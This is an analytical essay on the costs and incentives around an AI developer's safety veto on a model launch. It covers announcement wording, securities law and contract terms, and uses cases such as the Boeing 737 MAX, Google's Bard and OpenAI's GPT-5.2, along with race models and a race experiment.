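Delaying a launch for safety usually costs the company more than delaying it for quality. Launching a product that works badly brings refunds and poor reviews, so the company gives up little by waiting. But a dangerous model may work very well, and it could earn everything the sales team forecast while other people suffer most of the harm. Product managers will often ask for a quality delay themselves, but a safety delay may need somebody with the power to impose it.

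Some faults are problems of both quality and safety. A 12% error rate in an age check is poor quality, and it is also a safety problem when the check is what keeps children away from sexual material. The veto body should still record its reason, and the company should give the same reason in public. Customers will stop believing a company that blames safety whenever a product is unfinished, and developers of similar models will miss a warning if the company blames quality when it has found a danger.

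### When it pays to announce early

Saying nothing until sign-off has drawbacks too. Businesses need notice to test new software and train staff, and when Microsoft announced Copilot+ PCs, it urged IT departments to start preparing. Outsiders also need time to object. Recall's critics had four weeks before the planned launch on 18 June, and Microsoft changed the product in that time. If it had first revealed Recall on launch day, the weaker version would already have been on customers' computers. But Microsoft could have told critics what Recall did without naming a launch date.

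A company may also announce early so that buyers wait for its product instead of choosing a rival's. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, analyzed this in markets with network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use compatible ones. Suppose a better but incompatible product will arrive next year. Everyone who buys the old product this year gives next year's buyers another reason to choose the old one. If the new product's maker announces it now, some of this year's buyers wait, and the new product may win a market it would otherwise have lost.

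Farrell and Saloner found that such announcements can leave people better or worse off overall. Buyers who wait can gain, but owners of the old product may be left with fewer compatible users. Farrell and Saloner's model assumes that every announcement is true, an assumption that Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005) drop in *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects*.

In their model, one buyer arrives now and a second arrives a period later. The existing product is free and gives its owner a benefit *w* in each period, plus a network benefit Δ once both buyers own it. Suppose the new product turns out to be only slightly better. If the first buyer took the old product, the second does too, and the first gets 2*w* + Δ in total. If she waited, she gets only *w* + Δ, because the new product's price equals the full value of the improvement. She loses *w* by waiting, while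 the firm gains two customers.

The firm therefore wants her to wait whether or not the new product is much better, so she learns nothing from a single announcement. She can learn something only if the firm will launch another product later and wants to be believed then. Choi and colleagues find that firms with stronger research gain more from a good reputation, so they are more likely to tell the truth.

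In *Vaporware* (1996), Levy, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, applies similar reasoning to false release dates. A firm profits from a false date only if buyers expect the firm to be honest, and they trust it less once the date passes without a release. Levy compares a successful false date to cashing in a reputation.

Customers can't easily distinguish a company that lied about its launch date from one that meant it and then found a danger, since both miss the date. So an honest developer whose safety veto delays a launch will also lose some of its reputation, unless it said beforehand that the launch depended on a safety review.

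AI developers also have less to gain from making buyers wait than the firms in these models do. Choi and colleagues assume that a buyer can't switch after choosing the old product. A business that pays for an AI model by use can often switch to a rival's model for six weeks and then switch back, although it may have to rewrite some software. Their evidence comes from hardware, where Dranove and Gandal found that announcing DIVX, a competing disc format, slowed the adoption of DVD. The argument for an early announcement is stronger when the customer is a phone maker choosing a supplier for several years.

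### Three ways to write the same announcement

Suppose that, a month before the veto body's decision, a company has drafted this sentence: "Model X will be available to all customers on 14 May." It could publish one of these instead:

- **A window:** "We expect to release Model X between May and July."
- **A conditional date:** "We plan to release Model X on 14 May if it passes our safety review, which is still under way. We will confirm or change the date by 7 May."
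- **An announcement after sign-off:** "Model X passed our safety review on 7 May and will be available to all customers on 14 May."

In the earlier price table, a public date added $200 million to the cost of a delay. Assume that missing the whole window costs the same, and that missing the conditional date costs half as much because customers had a warning. If the company has made no other commitments, the veto body needs to see at least these chances of averting a $2 billion harm before it blocks the release:

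| Wording | 2-day delay | 42-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm date | 11% | 31% | 55% |
| Window | 1% | 21% | 55% |
| Conditional date | 6% | 26% | 50% |
| No announcement before sign-off | 1% | 21% | 45% |

The company can delay within the window at no extra cost, as long as it plans to launch near the beginning. If it aims for 30 July, it has a firm date again. Some readers will also remember only "May". A vague phrase can end up covering a long delay, as when Microsoft said a test of Recall would come in the "coming weeks" and it began about five months later.

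The conditional date is more useful to customers, but the 50% discount is a guess, and it applies only if people notice the condition. Headline writers tend to keep the date and drop the "if", so the company should put both in the same sentence and ask partners to do the same in their announcements. The promise to report back by 7 May should tell customers when they will get news without giving the veto body a new deadline, so "the review is continuing" has to be an acceptable answer.

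Waiting until sign-off to announce the date keeps the announcement from influencing the review. But it gives customers only a week's notice, and if a tester finds a serious fault on 10 May, the company faces all the consequences of having announced a firm date. For most models, it is probably best to describe the model and its known risks early, give a launch window to customers who need to plan, and announce the exact date only after sign-off.

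### What US securities law asks

Investors may also rely on a launch date. According to MacTech, Apple shareholder Eric Tucker filed a proposed class action in June 2025 alleging that false statements about Siri had hurt the company's share price. The Next Web noted that the $250 million settlement resolves the phone buyers' case but leaves other claims over Siri open.

The main American rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes a statement misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors who sue must also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The rule doesn't require a company to disclose every unfinished review. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate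 the part of the rule on misleading statements, but a half-truth can.

A launch date is a forecast, and the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies some protection for forecasts in private lawsuits. A company can qualify if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. A specific warning, such as "Our safety review is unfinished and could delay or prevent the release", is much better than a general remark that plans may change. Courts have rejected warnings that a problem might arise when it already had.

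The protection doesn't cover statements about the present, such as "the model has passed its safety tests". It also excludes statements connected with a company's first public share sale, so Anthropic had less protection in its November offering than it would normally have for a launch date announced now. Companies that don't yet file public reports, such as OpenAI, can't use it either, although Rule 10b-5 applies when they sell shares privately.

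Whether the executive can announce a launch date depends mostly on what she knows that day. If the tests have just begun and nothing looks wrong, she can probably announce 14 May with a clear warning. If the testers have told her they can't finish before June, she has no honest basis for the date, and courts have disagreed about whether a good warning protects a forecast the speaker knows to be false. If the veto body has already refused the release, she should not announce the date at all. The company can record what she knew in its commitment register, next to the entry for the date.

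A launch date that was reasonable when announced can also become unrealistic. Courts differ on when a company must update such a forecast, so the safest course is to correct the date promptly and, until then, stop employees who know about the delay from trading the company's shares. An executive who privately mentions a date to a fund manager may also oblige the company to announce it publicly, because Regulation FD generally requires a listed company to publish material information it gives to analysts or large investors.

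## Signing customers and partners before review is complete

A customer with a delivery date in its contract only has to show that the model is late, whereas an investor who sues over a missed launch date has to prove that the company misled the market. Courts rarely order a developer to hand over a model, so the customer will normally get money, and the contract largely determines how much.

### How a contract makes delay expensive

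Many contracts set in advance how much the developer owes for late delivery, a sum called liquidated damages. The customer doesn't have to prove its actual losses, provided the sum was a reasonable estimate when both sides agreed to it. At $50,000 a week, a six-week delay costs the developer $300,000 per customer. A customer that paid upfront may also want a refund for the weeks without the model.

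If customers have the right to terminate once the model is 30 days late, a 31-day delay may cost far more than a 29-day one. A veto body that needs five weeks for testing will then feel pressure to finish in four, even though the 30-day limit had nothing to do with how long the tests take.

Exclusive contracts make it harder for either side to find a replacement. A partner that has agreed to use only one developer's models can't switch to a rival's when a model is late, so it will want more compensation. If a developer has given one distributor sole rights to a model, it can't turn to another when that distributor objects to a delay.

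The largest claims probably come from partners whose own launches depend on the model. PC makers could sell their computers without Recall, but a phone maker whose main new feature needs a particular model may have ordered parts, booked advertising and promised shops a date. The developer's commitment register won't include these commitments unless somebody asks the phone maker about them.

### Boeing's promise to Southwest

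In December 2011 Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, a version of its best-selling jet with larger engines. Southwest Airlines, the MAX's first American customer, already flew the previous version, the 737 NG, and wanted its pilots to be able to switch between the two. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the terms of Southwest's agreement with Boeing. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after two MAX crashes had killed 346 people.

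Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for every MAX it delivered if, for any reason, pilots couldn't fly the two versions interchangeably. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator sessions or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse direct training costs beyond ten hours. AirInsight quotes the committee describing the payment instead as a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

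The committee put the potential bill at nearly $400 million. That figure seems to combine the 34 aircraft Southwest already had, 246 firm orders and 115 aircraft it had only an option to buy. Without the options, the bill would be $280 million. Boeing had tied this money to a safety decision almost five years before the FAA made it, and would owe it even if simulator training turned out to be essential.

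Boeing aimed to design the aircraft so that pilots would need no more than computer-based training, which the FAA calls Level B. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator to respond when MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, activated unexpectedly. The pilot found the result "catastrophic", but Boeing didn't tell the FAA. In June 2013, an internal email warned that there could be "greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was new. Boeing also left out a backup way of calculating airspeed, partly because including it might have led to simulator training.

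Meanwhile, Boeing was making the same promise to other customers. In July 2014 it announced that pilots of the older version "will not require a simulator course". It didn't mention that the FAA still had to decide this, and the decision was two years away. Four months earlier, Boeing had included a small note in a presentation to Ethiopian Airlines saying that the training level depended on certification.

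The FAA group that set training requirements disagreed with Boeing at first. In May 2015 it listed six systems that might require more training, although MCAS wasn't one of them. That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, wrote that failing to get Level B for one of the six would be "a planet-killer for the MAX". In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS much more control over the aircraft. The group approved Level B training that August and didn't learn of the change to MCAS until after the first crash.

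Some airlines still considered training their pilots in simulators voluntarily. In June 2017 Forkner complained in a message that Lion Air might need a simulator, and around that time he talked at least one airline out of the training. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, after faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push their noses down repeatedly. Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots in January 2020. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

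#### Whether the contract caused any of this

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure showed that Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid simulator training and worked hard to avoid it, but it did not show that the Southwest contract caused any particular decision. The committee learned the contract's terms from a 2019 letter from Southwest. The MAX's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief engineer, Michael Teal, said they had taken no part in negotiating the contract and were largely unaware of it. Neither believed Forkner had taken part.

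Boeing would have wanted Level B even without the contract. Airlines had ordered nearly 4,700 MAX aircraft by the first crash, and Boeing's sales pitch to all of them relied on cheap training. Simulators were also scarce, with only 34 full-motion MAX simulators worldwide as late as January 2020. Forkner was writing about that shortage in 2015 when he warned that a higher training level would be "unrecoverable" for early customers.

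Leverkuhn and Teal also argued that keeping the two versions alike was safer, because a pilot who flies both on the same day shouldn't have to remember which one he is in. The argument has some merit, but it doesn't justify withholding a bad simulator result from the regulator. Leverkuhn conceded that the larger effect of missing Level B would have been that Boeing had to compensate airlines. The contract is therefore good evidence of what Boeing had promised, but weaker evidence of why its engineers acted as they did.

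The contract gave Boeing, which supplied much of the FAA's evidence, a reason to want a particular answer, even though the FAA itself owed Southwest nothing. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group about MCAS. Its agreement with the department described the training decision as based on "incomplete and inaccurate information". A veto body can therefore make a bad decision because of a penalty it wouldn't pay, if its evidence comes from people who want to avoid that penalty.

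Boeing agreed to pay its airline customers $1.77 billion in compensation, more than four times the largest estimate of what it would have owed Southwest. The government later dropped the prosecution under a new agreement that included a $487.2 million fine, according to American Machinist's *Boeing’s 737 MAX Plea Deal Approved*.

An AI developer could make the same kind of promise without mentioning a date. Suppose it guarantees a security company that a new model will answer 99% of its questions about software flaws, and agrees to pay a rebate if the model doesn't. If testers then find that the model helps attackers, the obvious fix is to make it refuse more of those questions, which would trigger the rebate. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's contract review would be a natural place to catch such a term.

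### What AI developers promise in their standard terms

AI developers' published standard terms commit them to very little about future models. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes OpenAI's basic promise to business customers: "OpenAI will deliver the Services to Customer for the Services Term." That promise doesn't mention a model or a date, so withholding an unreleased model wouldn't obviously break it.

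OpenAI promises even less about previews. Its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, offer alpha, preview, early-access and beta services "as-is", with no warranty that they will ever be generally available. The terms also exclude these services from OpenAI's promises to cover certain legal claims against its customers, and they take priority over the customer's main agreement if the two conflict.

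xAI likewise offers test features "as is" and at the customer's own risk. It also treats them as confidential, which helps the veto body because a customer that can't mention a feature can't announce a launch built on it. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure have long reserved the right to change or withdraw previews without notice, and Microsoft's preview terms add that it may never release them generally.

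A preview label protects a developer from customers' claims if it withdraws the model, but the label doesn't make the model safer. A company could still release an unreviewed model to millions of people by calling it a preview. Reviewers therefore have to sign off before the preview as well as the full launch.

Standard terms can let customers leave when a provider changes a service they already use. Under the June 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI must tell a customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to choose to leave, with 30 days' written notice. This right doesn't cover beta features. A new safeguard that blocks many useful answers could count as such an update, so adding one carries a small risk of losing customers.

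That version is no longer current, since ConductAtlas records a later agreement that took effect on 1 January 2026. Large buyers can also get different terms. For example, OpenAI's version for US government customers adds wording to the same clause.

Anthropic has wide freedom to withdraw restricted models. Its *Service specific terms* let it suspend or discontinue optional programmes that give approved customers certain models or capabilities, "with notice, if any", as each programme's terms specify. For ordinary customers, ConductAtlas quotes commercial terms that let either side end the contract for convenience, though Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. Anthropic can end the contract immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. A decision by its executives that a model is too dangerous wouldn't meet that test unless a law also prohibited the service.

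Google Cloud has long promised in its main terms to give 12 months' notice before discontinuing a generally available service, unless it offers a materially similar replacement. The terms include exceptions for some changes, including those that address a material security risk. A safety hold clause could likewise include the option of offering a replacement.

Some business software companies also ask buyers not to rely on future features. In Salesforce's standard contract, customers agree that their purchases don't depend on future functions or on the company's public comments about them. OpenAI's Service terms have no general clause like this, and the beta section comes closest. Adding one would be easy, but it would do little for a customer that bought the service because a salesperson promised the next model.

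When a business pays by use under terms like these, it adds almost nothing to the cost of a veto beyond the risk of losing that customer. Most of the legal cost comes from negotiated contracts, which companies rarely publish, so an outsider can't conclude from a developer's standard terms that a veto would cost it little.

### Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's AI models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. They said in a joint statement that the models would help run a more personal Siri "coming this year". Apple later planned that release for September. The companies didn't publish the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether Google promised Apple a particular version, or what Google would owe if it withheld a model.

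That last question matters more than the size of the deal. If Apple built Siri on a version of Gemini that had already passed Google's review, a veto on the next version wouldn't delay Siri. If Apple needed an unfinished model by September, Google's reviewers would have faced Apple's deadline as well as Google's own, and Apple had already postponed Siri once.

A developer can avoid this problem by promising partners only models that have passed review, with the option to switch to newer ones once those pass too. The partner's first product will use a slightly older model, but that may be an acceptable tradeoff for a phone that has to work on a fixed day in September.

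### A draft safety hold clause

Some customers will insist on a model that hasn't passed review. A safety hold clause tells them in advance what happens if it fails. In plain words, it might read:

1. The Developer may delay, restrict or withhold Model X if its Safety Committee decides that the model isn't safe to release as planned, or if the Committee hasn't finished its review. An unfinished review counts only if testers had working access to the final version at least 30 working days before the delivery date. Nobody else at the Developer can make this decision. A hold under this clause is not a breach.
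2. The Developer will send the Customer a statement signed by the Committee within two working days of the start of the hold, and an update every two weeks. It can leave out details that would help somebody misuse the model.
3. During the hold, the Customer can use the Developer's latest approved model at 20% below the price of Model X.
4. A Customer that declines the substitute pays nothing during the hold. The Developer will refund any fees already paid for that period, up to a quarter of the annual fee, and owes no other compensation for the hold.
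5. If the hold lasts more than 90 days, either side can end the contract. The Developer will then refund any fees paid for the time after the contract ends.

The first part gives the trigger to the veto body because management has too many other reasons to delay a product. A customer would be foolish to accept a clause that let a sales director declare a safety problem whenever the engineers fell behind. The trigger also covers restrictions, so the developer can add safeguards without owing the kind of payment Boeing promised Southwest. The 30 working days match the review window worked out earlier, and a developer with a longer window should increase the number.

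The notice helps customers plan, but it shouldn't set a new deadline for the review, so an update that says only "testing continues" has to be enough. The substitute is the most valuable to customers, but the developer can provide it only by keeping an older approved model running.

The refund cap matters only to customers that stay longer than 90 days, because the cap is a quarter of the annual fee, which covers about 91 days. Without an end date, a customer might wait for a model that never arrives. But the end date makes the cost jump on day 90, so the company should set that date well beyond the delays it normally expects.

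### A six-week hold with 200 customers

Suppose 200 customers have signed one-year contracts for Model X. Each pays $50,000 a week and costs $20,000 a week to serve, so the developer makes $30,000 a week from each. Without the clause, each customer gets $50,000 for every week of delay and can leave after 30 days. Thirty of them leave at the end of the sixth week, and the developer loses the profit from their remaining 46 weeks. Five customers have also negotiated payments of $8 million each if the delay ruins their own launches.

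With the clause, 160 customers accept the older model at $40,000 a week, and the other 40 pay nothing until Model X arrives. The older model costs the same to serve. Nobody can leave during the six weeks. In both cases, ten of the customers who stay are annoyed enough not to renew, and each costs the developer another year's profit. All these figures are invented.

| Cost of a six-week delay | Without the clause | With the clause |
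|---|---|---|
| Profit lost during the delay | $36.0m | $16.8m |
| Liquidated damages | $60.0m | $0 |
| Customers who leave early | $41.4m | $0 |
| Payments for partners' launches | $40.0m | $0 |
| Customers who don't renew | $15.6m | $15.6m |
| Total | $193.0m | $32.4m |

The clause saves about $161 million. In the earlier example of a $2 billion harm, these contracts would raise the threshold for blocking the release from 21% to 29%. The clause brings the threshold back to 21%, so the veto body could decide almost as if the sales team had signed no contracts.

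### Discounts, false holds and lost trust

Buyers may refuse the clause or want a discount for accepting it. A 2% discount on these contracts would cost the developer $10.4 million a year. It would cost the same whether or not the developer delays a launch, so it doesn't raise the price of a veto. On cost alone, the discount is worth paying if the chance of a six-week safety delay is above about 6.5%. If one launch in five had such a delay, the developer could afford a discount of about 6%. Few companies know how often safety problems delay their launches, and delays for ordinary reasons don't count toward that rate.

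The five customers with their own launches are the most likely to refuse the clause and also the most expensive. If they kept their old terms and everyone else accepted the clause, the delay would cost about $75 million, more than twice as much as if all 200 accepted. The sales team should offer those five a model that has already passed review, or wait for sign-off before signing them. If it does neither, the full cost of their contracts counts towards the cap on commitments.

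Sellers may misuse the clause too. If Model X is six weeks late because training went badly, the developer saves the same $161 million by persuading its veto body to call the delay a safety hold. The body would then be under pressure to find a danger, which would make its real warnings less believable. The rule about testers' access prevents the simplest version of this, since a model that reaches testers late doesn't qualify for a hold just because the review is unfinished. Customers could also ask for an outside auditor to check the dates and the committee's signed decision, and for double damages if a hold is false.

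A contract clause can't make customers trust a developer that has let them down. In the example, the ten customers that don't renew account for almost half of the remaining cost. A developer can reduce that loss by telling customers before they sign how many of its recent models were late, and by how much, though some will then choose a rival.

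## Responding when a rival announces first

The more customers a rival takes, the more a veto costs. In the worked example, a six-week delay costs $10 million a day in lost profit. Suppose a competitor launches a similar model two weeks into that delay. Some customers who would have waited leave, and the loss doubles to $20 million a day for the remaining four weeks. The delay costs $700 million instead of $420 million. If the possible harm is $2 billion, the veto body needs at least a 35% chance of averting it to justify blocking the release, up from 21%.

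The company can't prevent that increase, but it often adds to it by announcing a date of its own. In the earlier price table, a public date added $200 million, which would bring the threshold here to 45%. The company has then made the rival's date its own deadline and remains committed to it even if the rival postpones.

The pressure can be strongest before the rival launches, as it reportedly was with GPT-4o, while the company can still be first. Launching a couple of days earlier can then seem important, even if most customers would hardly notice the difference.

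### Bard and the new Bing

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" because the chatbot might threaten Google's search business (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). On 6 February 2023 he announced the chatbot Bard and promised the public access within weeks. Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February, and Google held its own event in Paris the next day. Google's advertising for Bard included a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February, although investors may have been reacting to Microsoft's progress as well as to the mistake.

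Google let employees try Bard that month, and many warned that it wasn't ready, according to Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*. Bard's advice on landing a plane and on scuba diving could have gotten someone killed. One employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Almost 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*.

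In a March risk evaluation, Google's own reviewers found that Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. Digital Trends reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list on 21 March. Gennai had said that a quicker launch might require some compromises, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*. She replied that the decision was not solely hers, 9to5Google noted. A spokesperson said Google was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles.

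These articles all relay a single Bloomberg investigation, which drew on conversations with 18 people, according to OnMSFT's *Is Google Bard a pathological liar?* (2023). The main details are specific enough that Google could have denied them, but it didn't do so in the replies quoted in these articles.

The competition's effect on the release date is less clear. Pichai said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and that the product still had many problems at the time. If he meant a few months after ChatGPT, Bard came out roughly when it would have anyway. The order of events in February is better evidence that rivals affected the date of Bard's announcement than the date of its release.

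Because of the announcement, by March the evaluators were judging a product that their chief executive had already promised to the public. They still opposed its release, so somebody had to overrule them, which left evidence that reporters could find. SiliconANGLE (2023) pointed out that ChatGPT and Bing also stated falsehoods with great confidence. Google could therefore have argued that one more unreliable chatbot added little danger. Some developers have since written this argument into their safety policies.

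### GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best model on several tests. Two weeks later, on 1 December, Sam Altman declared a code red. In a memo, he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Schechner, Jin and Hagey reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025) that he also wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

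The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December and moved it up. According to the Wall Street Journal, some employees asked for a delay to improve the model, and executives refused. The newspaper didn't describe these requests as safety objections, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI overrode its safety reviewers. Under the restart rules described earlier, though, further improvements to the model would have required more safety testing.

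Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, denied that Gemini 3 had determined GPT-5.2's release date. She said the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said OpenAI had worked on the model for "many months", and other executives told reporters it would be wrong to see it as a response to Gemini 3 (Axios, 2025, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*). Simo also said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

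OpenAI also said that outside customers, including Notion, Shopify and Zoom, had been testing the model for several weeks. Kahn concluded that OpenAI must have finished it before the code red. That supports Simo's claim that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in a hurry, but a company can work on a model for months and still bring the launch forward by two weeks. The customers might have tested an earlier version.

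Altman told staff in his memo that a new reasoning model would come out the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, Goldman reported. A date given only to staff is normally easy to change, but The Information published details of the memo almost immediately, and after that a delay would have looked like a failure to answer Google. An executive who wants to keep a date flexible should leave it out of any message that thousands of employees will read.

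OpenAI's other commitments made Google's success look more dangerous. Keegan, summarizing the Journal's report in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, wrote that Altman seemed worried that OpenAI might not earn enough to pay for $1.4 trillion in signed deals if ChatGPT lost favour. Losing users for years could leave OpenAI unable to pay those bills. But a two-week delay would barely have affected its ability to pay, for the same reason that Anthropic's compute contracts add almost nothing to the cost of a short veto.

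On the day GPT-5.2 launched, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had "had less of an impact on our metrics than we feared", as quoted by The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push to counter Google's Gemini 3*. He expected the code red to end by January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. He had good reason to sound calm that day, but if he was right, OpenAI had overestimated the harm of being second. Most companies will probably overestimate it too in the first two weeks after a rival's launch, when they have read the rival's test scores but have little data on how many customers have left. The finance department can keep a record of what each rival launch cost the company and use it to estimate the cost of the next one. OpenAI would have plenty of data for this, since its research chief said the company had declared code reds before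 (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025)).

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first matters. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

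A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. A team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With *n* teams, these effects balance at

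*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore lower safety. A larger μ raises it because skill then decides more of the race and cutting corners decides less.

If everyone's skill is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1, so it chooses less safety when the race is close. If the leader chose a higher level, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety, and would want to.

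These formulas give the following average risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity, *e* | Range of skill, μ | Risk if skill is unknown | Risk if skill is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 42% |

In the model, information about the teams' progress makes the race more dangerous. Two half-hostile teams that know nothing about it choose full safety, but the same teams risk disaster 42% of the time once they can see who is ahead. Launch announcements and published test scores provide this information. A company that learns its rival is close behind has more reason to cut its review than one that can only guess.

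The model exaggerates what is at stake in an ordinary launch. Its teams race once for a single prize, whereas OpenAI and Google both kept selling chatbots after December 2025 and released better ones within months. But the model understates the risk by assuming that a disaster hurts the winner as much as everyone else. A company that can leave half of the damage to outsiders will choose less safety than the model predicts. The percentages therefore help show what raises the risk, but they don't estimate the risk of any real launch.

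### Safe and unsafe choices in an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar race. They recruited participants online, paired them up and asked each to run a company developing a technology. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half.

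Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more immediately: 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for choosing Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from then on, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

A winner could lose everything. The chance of this was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. In a nine-round race against a player who always chose Safe, someone who always chose Unsafe could expect about 109 units at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 12 at 90%. If both players always chose Safe, each would get 59.

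The researchers had predicted that people facing a 90% maximum risk would play more safely than those facing 60%, but they found no significant difference. They had also expected people willing to gamble in a separate test to choose Unsafe more often, and the data didn't support that either. They added the 10% group later.

The paper's title refers to results from further analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that they would choose Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if their opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

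The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe next. This association was barely significant when the analysis included first-round choices (*p* = 0.048) and not significant when it excluded them (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those who were ahead choosing Unsafe more often. So the experiment supports the idea that people copy a rival's risks better than it supports the idea in the paper's title.

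The study also can't show that competition itself causes unsafe behaviour, because every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this and note that a player's choices depend on the whole history of the race, so the associations needn't be causal. Setbacks in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an unsafe AI model may hurt thousands of strangers. The players were also volunteers on a website, without the safety team or legal department a company might have. Still, when one company shortens its tests and another hears about it, the second may plausibly copy the first.

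### When a rival's release lowers the safety bar

Some safety policies explicitly allow this kind of copying through a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer relax a safeguard when a rival has released a comparably risky system. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

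The clause presumably remains in force until OpenAI finishes its planned rewrite of the framework, which could tighten it, drop it or loosen it.

Anthropic's earlier policies had a similar clause in a footnote, where Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government for regulation. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, went further. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

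OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival has done about safety, while Anthropic's depends on how close the rival is, even if the rival is careful. Anthropic's condition resembles the race model's result for public skill, in which the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. It would also be harder for an outsider to check, because companies can keep disputing who is ahead and what counts as a significant lead.

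There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's badly protected model, withholding a better-protected one may prevent very little harm. Suppose a model would do $2 billion of harm if it were the only one of its kind, but adds only $200 million because a similar one is already on sale. A six-week delay that cost $420 million wouldn't be worth it, even if it were certain to prevent all of the added harm. The delay might also cause harm by sending customers to the more dangerous product. A careful company that always waits could also have less money for safety research and less influence over how the technology develops.

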